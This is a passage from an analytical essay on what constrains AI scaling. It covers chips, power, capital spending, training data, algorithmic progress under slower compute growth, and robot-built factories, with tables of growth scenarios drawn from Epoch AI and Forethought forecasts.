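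Power has therefore been a serious limit, as predicted in the 2024 study, but the evidence now suggests that chips will be the tighter limit for the next few years. Understanding why the tightest limit changes is probably more useful than ranking the limits. When one input runs short, its price rises and suppliers expand, so the shortage moves to whatever takes longer to build.

### Money

This expansion depends on funding. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that companies would soon be spending almost $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow,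 raise money from investors or draw on their savings.

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that the largest training systems cannot keep growing at their recent pace for long without enormous commercial returns. Their speed rose about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Computation per dollar improved only about 1.4-fold a year, so most of the growth came from higher spending. If the trend continued, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* describes the first figure as barely plausible and the second as unlikely to be spent unless AI has become far more capable by then. If spending stopped growing after 2028, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase projected for 2022 to 2028 would take 22 years.

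The first part of this forecast is roughly on course. Microsoft's Fairwater site, with 2.3 GW for computing in 2028, would cost about $115 billion at Patel's $50 billion per gigawatt. The later slowdown is more debatable. One reader of the essay expects chip production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold, for combined growth of 1.56-fold a year, which would cut the 22 years to 17. The same reader expects chip designers' profit margins to shrink once demand grows more slowly. According to the essay, even removing those margins entirely would save less than three years, because it can happen only once.

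Revenue has grown much faster than anyone could have assumed when the essay appeared in 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI cites reports that it was approaching $45 billion by May. Figures in the company's October prospectus support this, implying actual sales of around $16 billion in the first half of the year.

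A rough calculation shows whether such growth could support the spending. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion a year pays for 20 GW. Patel puts the rent on a gigawatt at about $10 billion a year, so customers would have to spend another $200 billion a year on AI computing to fill each year's new capacity. Anthropic added about $36 billion of annualised revenue between January and May, a pace of around $90 billion a year. At that pace, one company would bring in almost half of the required increase. However, Anthropic also has staff and other costs to cover, and some of the new chips will run things like advertising systems instead.

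That makes present spending look affordable, but faster growth would cost far more. Anthropic and OpenAI have outgrown the industry because they started small, with perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling, capital spending would then have to more than double every year. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy.

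Investors may also slow scaling by waiting for results. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they will pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns, and only then consider the next one. Each tenfold increase also adds about a year to the wait, because a company that could once rent chips immediately now needs new buildings, power plants and eventually chip factories. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

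This slowdown has not appeared yet. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI finds no statistically significant sign of a further decline in that growth rate. Investors can also judge by revenue from existing models before the next site opens. But the longest delays come from new chip factories, which the industry has only recently begun to depend on.

### If design became instant today

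Suppose design becomes instant in late 2026, but companies still have to raise money, get permits and build things, and robots do no more than they do now. The table shows what could change for each input.

| Input | Three months | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Better code, tools and fine-tuning; ideas that small tests can confirm | Several new generations of model | An early surge, possibly fading | Perhaps near the limit of what hardware allows |
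| Chips for experiments and training | Nearly the same stock, used better or rented from others | 2 to 3 times as much computing capacity | 12 to 27 times on recent trends; 3 times with flat spending | 30 to 200 times |
| Training data | Many new tasks that a program can check | Still enough text for most runs | Public text probably used up | Large new collections of real-world measurements |
| Time in sequence | One long training run | Two to four long runs, or about eight of six weeks | Shorter runs, but experiments still wait for results | Depends on how fast experiments become |
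| Chip design | Better software for existing chips | First chips from new designs | New designs in most new data centres | New kinds of device |
| Chip manufacture | Small gains in yield and machine speed | More packaging; fuller use of existing lines | First output from factories approved now | Several rounds of new factories |
| Power | Existing sites | On-site gas; sites already under construction | New power plants and large campuses | New transmission lines and reactors |
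| Money | Funds already raised | More debt and new investors | Depends on AI revenue | Depends on AI's share of the economy |
| **Likely binding constraint** | **Chips for experiments** | **Chips for experiments** | **Chip manufacture** | **Money** |

In the first three months, almost nothing physical would change. A laboratory would have millions of ideas and the same chips to test them on. It could rent more chips, since the five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent the whole of xAI's first Colossus site, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents. But every laboratory would try to do the same, and the price of chips would rise sharply.

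After a year the stock of chips would have grown two- to threefold, mostly from orders placed before the experiment began. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, with a 1.35-fold gain from more efficient chips and a 1.65-fold gain from making more of them. Instant design could raise only the efficiency gain, and the new chips would take about a year to be manufactured and reach a data centre.

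Better design might also make the shortage of experiments worse. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Newer systems have faster memory and better connections between chips, which help agents more than the increase in operations per second suggests. If this trend continued, the supply of automated researchers would grow faster than the computation available for their experiments.

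Over three years, which limit binds first depends on the chip factories that companies approve now. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing factory takes about two years and a new one four to five, including permits. Large data centres and their power plants take two to three years, so they could just about keep up with the supply of chips. Chip manufacture is therefore the most likely limit, though local power shortages would still delay some sites. Money would be the main limit instead if revenue growth stalled, and the supply of text could become the main limit on models' general knowledge.

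Any of the physical shortages could ease within ten years if companies can pay for the expansion. Patel thinks the chip industry may catch up with demand by about 2035, which would make the cost of energy more important. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that AI will have about 370 GW by 2031, less than half of what it estimates the world's lithography machines could support.

The range of 30 to 200 times over ten years comes from two simple cases. In the first, spending stays flat and growth of 1.4-fold a year gives 29 times. In the second, factories produce 200 GW of AI chips a year from 2030 and each chip lasts five years, so the stock levels off at 1,000 GW. That is about 17 times the capacity of late 2026, if the world has around 60 GW then. If computation per watt also kept rising 1.28-fold a year, it would improve about 12-fold over the ten years, bringing the total to about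 200 times.

Money looks more likely than power to be the limit in 2036 because it limits everything else. Even if chips and power were cheap and plentiful, buyers would still have to expect to earn their money back. Power could still be the limit if governments made permits harder to get, and a ranking that far ahead deserves little weight.

### What slower chip growth demands of algorithms

Faster progress in algorithms can make up for slow growth in compute. If each year compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. The next table shows how fast algorithms would have to improve to keep that rate with fewer new chips.

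| Growth in compute per year | Algorithmic gain needed per year | Pace of algorithmic progress compared with 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 1.0 |
| 2.5× | 4.8× | 1.4 |
| 2× | 6× | 1.6 |
| 1.5× | 8× | 1.9 |
| 1× | 12× | 2.3 |

The last column compares how often efficiency doubles. An eightfold gain is three doublings and a threefold gain is about 1.6, so algorithms have to improve 1.9 times as fast. The answer depends heavily on three assumptions, though this speedup sounds easy for a laboratory with millions of automated researchers.

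#### How well labour replaces research compute

Slower chip growth leaves less compute for both research and training. In the simplest case (r = 1), algorithmic efficiency is proportional to all the research done so far, and both have tripled each year. If research compute now grows only 1.5-fold a year and unlimited automated labour arrives all at once, research speeds up to a ceiling. With labour and compute weighted equally, that ceiling is set by ρ, which measures how well labour can replace compute. After that, research can grow no faster than its compute, at 1.5-fold a year.

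| ρ | Research speeds up by | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Gain in year 3 | Three years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2× | 3.7× | 2.1× | 1.8× | 14× |
| −0.5 | 4× | 6.4× | 2.3× | 1.8× | 27× |
| −0.2 | 32× | 44× | 2.5× | 1.9× | 207× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× | 1,390× | 2.5× | 1.9× | 6,600× |
| Needed for 12-fold total growth | | 8× | 8× | 8× | 512× |

In every row, the gains are largest early on. At ρ = −0.5, a fourfold speed-up falls short of the eightfold gain even in the first year, because the researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. At ρ = −0.2, the first-year gain is very large, but the three-year total is still below 512. The total passes 512 only at ρ = −0.1, and that case assumes far more labour than existing chips could run.

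These results are illustrative and depend on r. With r = 1.5, the three-year gain at ρ = −0.2 would be about 1,600 instead of 207. The model may also make progress fade too quickly. If research compute and labour both stopped growing, the pace of algorithmic progress in the model would halve in 11 months. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* guesses that this would take two or three years. If ρ is zero or above, there is no ceiling and progress could keep accelerating. If labour cannot replace experiments at all, instant design adds nothing and algorithms improve less than threefold a year.

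#### Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale

The table of required gains treats the past threefold improvement as the work of researchers. Some of it may have come from running older ideas on more chips, and that part would shrink along with chip growth. New ideas would then have to supply more of the eightfold gain:

- If none of the past gain came from scale, new ideas have to arrive 1.9 times as fast as before.
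- If half of it did, they have to arrive 3.5 times as fast.
- If 88% did, as Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction implies, they have to arrive almost 14 times as fast.

The 88% figure is uncertain, but even the middle case nearly doubles the required speed-up. A developer that measured its algorithms only at a fixed size would also underestimate the coming loss.

#### Whether checkable tasks teach general skill

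Twelvefold growth in effective compute helps less if there is nothing useful to train on. In 2025, *Slowdown After 2028* found no public evidence that training on checkable tasks improved models at tasks far removed from competition mathematics and coding, and predicted that the question would be mostly settled by 2028. Later experiments on small models had mixed results.

If skill at programming and mathematics carries over widely to other work, automated researchers can produce as many training tasks as their chips can run, and the supply of text no longer matters much. If it doesn't, effective compute could still grow 12-fold for programming and mathematics while models improved slowly at medicine, law or management. The software feedback loop might continue in that case, but the revenue that pays for new chips might not, because it depends on selling models for many other kinds of work.

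Slower chip growth would delay the shortage of text. At a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, a developer using 40 trillion tokens would need 300 trillion after about three years if compute grew fourfold a year, or after about ten years if it grew 1.5-fold. Chips and text are therefore unlikely to be equally scarce at the same time, unless developers train smaller models on much more data.

### When robots build the factories and power plants

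So far people have done all the building. If robots could mine materials and build and run factories and power stations, AI could also expand its own supply of chips. Forethought estimates that this could increase the number of chips by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by another nine if machines in space captured all of the sun's output.

The argument is that such growth would feed on itself, because twice as many robots can build twice as much, including twice as many robots. That alone gives steady exponential growth. If the robots also improve their own design, even slightly, each doubling takes less time than the last. Scarce materials could slow this growth, because each tonne takes more work to mine as the best deposits run out. Forethought replies that innovation has more than made up for this in the past.

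Five orders of magnitude is about 17 doublings, so the doubling time decides whether this matters within a decade.

| Time for each doubling | Time to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 33 years |
| 9 months, the recent rate for new AI computing capacity | 12 years |
| 1 month | 17 months |
| 3 days | 7 weeks |

Robots would have to reach the nine-month rate just to match recent growth. Human workers reached that rate with rising budgets and factory capacity taken from phones and computers, and neither source of growth can continue indefinitely. In Forethought's gradual scenario, an explosion involving all three feedback loops starts at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024, and doubling times fall to months or less only later. In its rapid scenario, a large surge in software comes first and produces technology that shortens construction delays.

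Forethought's fastest example is fruit flies, which can double their numbers, brains included, in days. This shows that matter can copy complicated computing machinery very quickly. But flies are a weak guide to factories, because a fly grows from food that other organisms have already made, while robots would have to start with ore and sand. Forethought also notes that a fly's brain cannot run different kinds of software as a chip can, and that machines able to do so might take longer to copy. However, faster copying might be possible, because evolution never selected flies for making computers as fast as possible.

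A more practical objection concerns the slowest parts of the chain. Robots that could assemble a data centre would still need lithography machines, so they would also have to copy the specialised workshops that make parts for those machines, and the equipment in the workshops. Forethought expects progress in the quicker steps to help AI shorten the slow ones. That is plausible for steps that are slow because few people know how to do them, but less convincing for the weeks a wafer spends in a factory or for tests of whether a machine will last for years.

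People could also refuse to approve the necessary construction. Forethought's highest growth rates would require building on a scale that no government has ever considered, and Texas paused grid connections over far smaller plans.

The full five orders of magnitude of growth would be hard to fit on the planet, even with permission. Growing 100,000-fold from the 30 GW of late 2025 gives 3,000 terawatts, roughly 150 times humanity's present energy use. Sunlight at ground level averages around 175 watts per square metre over day and night, so solar panels that convert a fifth of it would have to cover more than half of the Earth's land to supply that much power. Four orders of magnitude would need an area about the size of Brazil.
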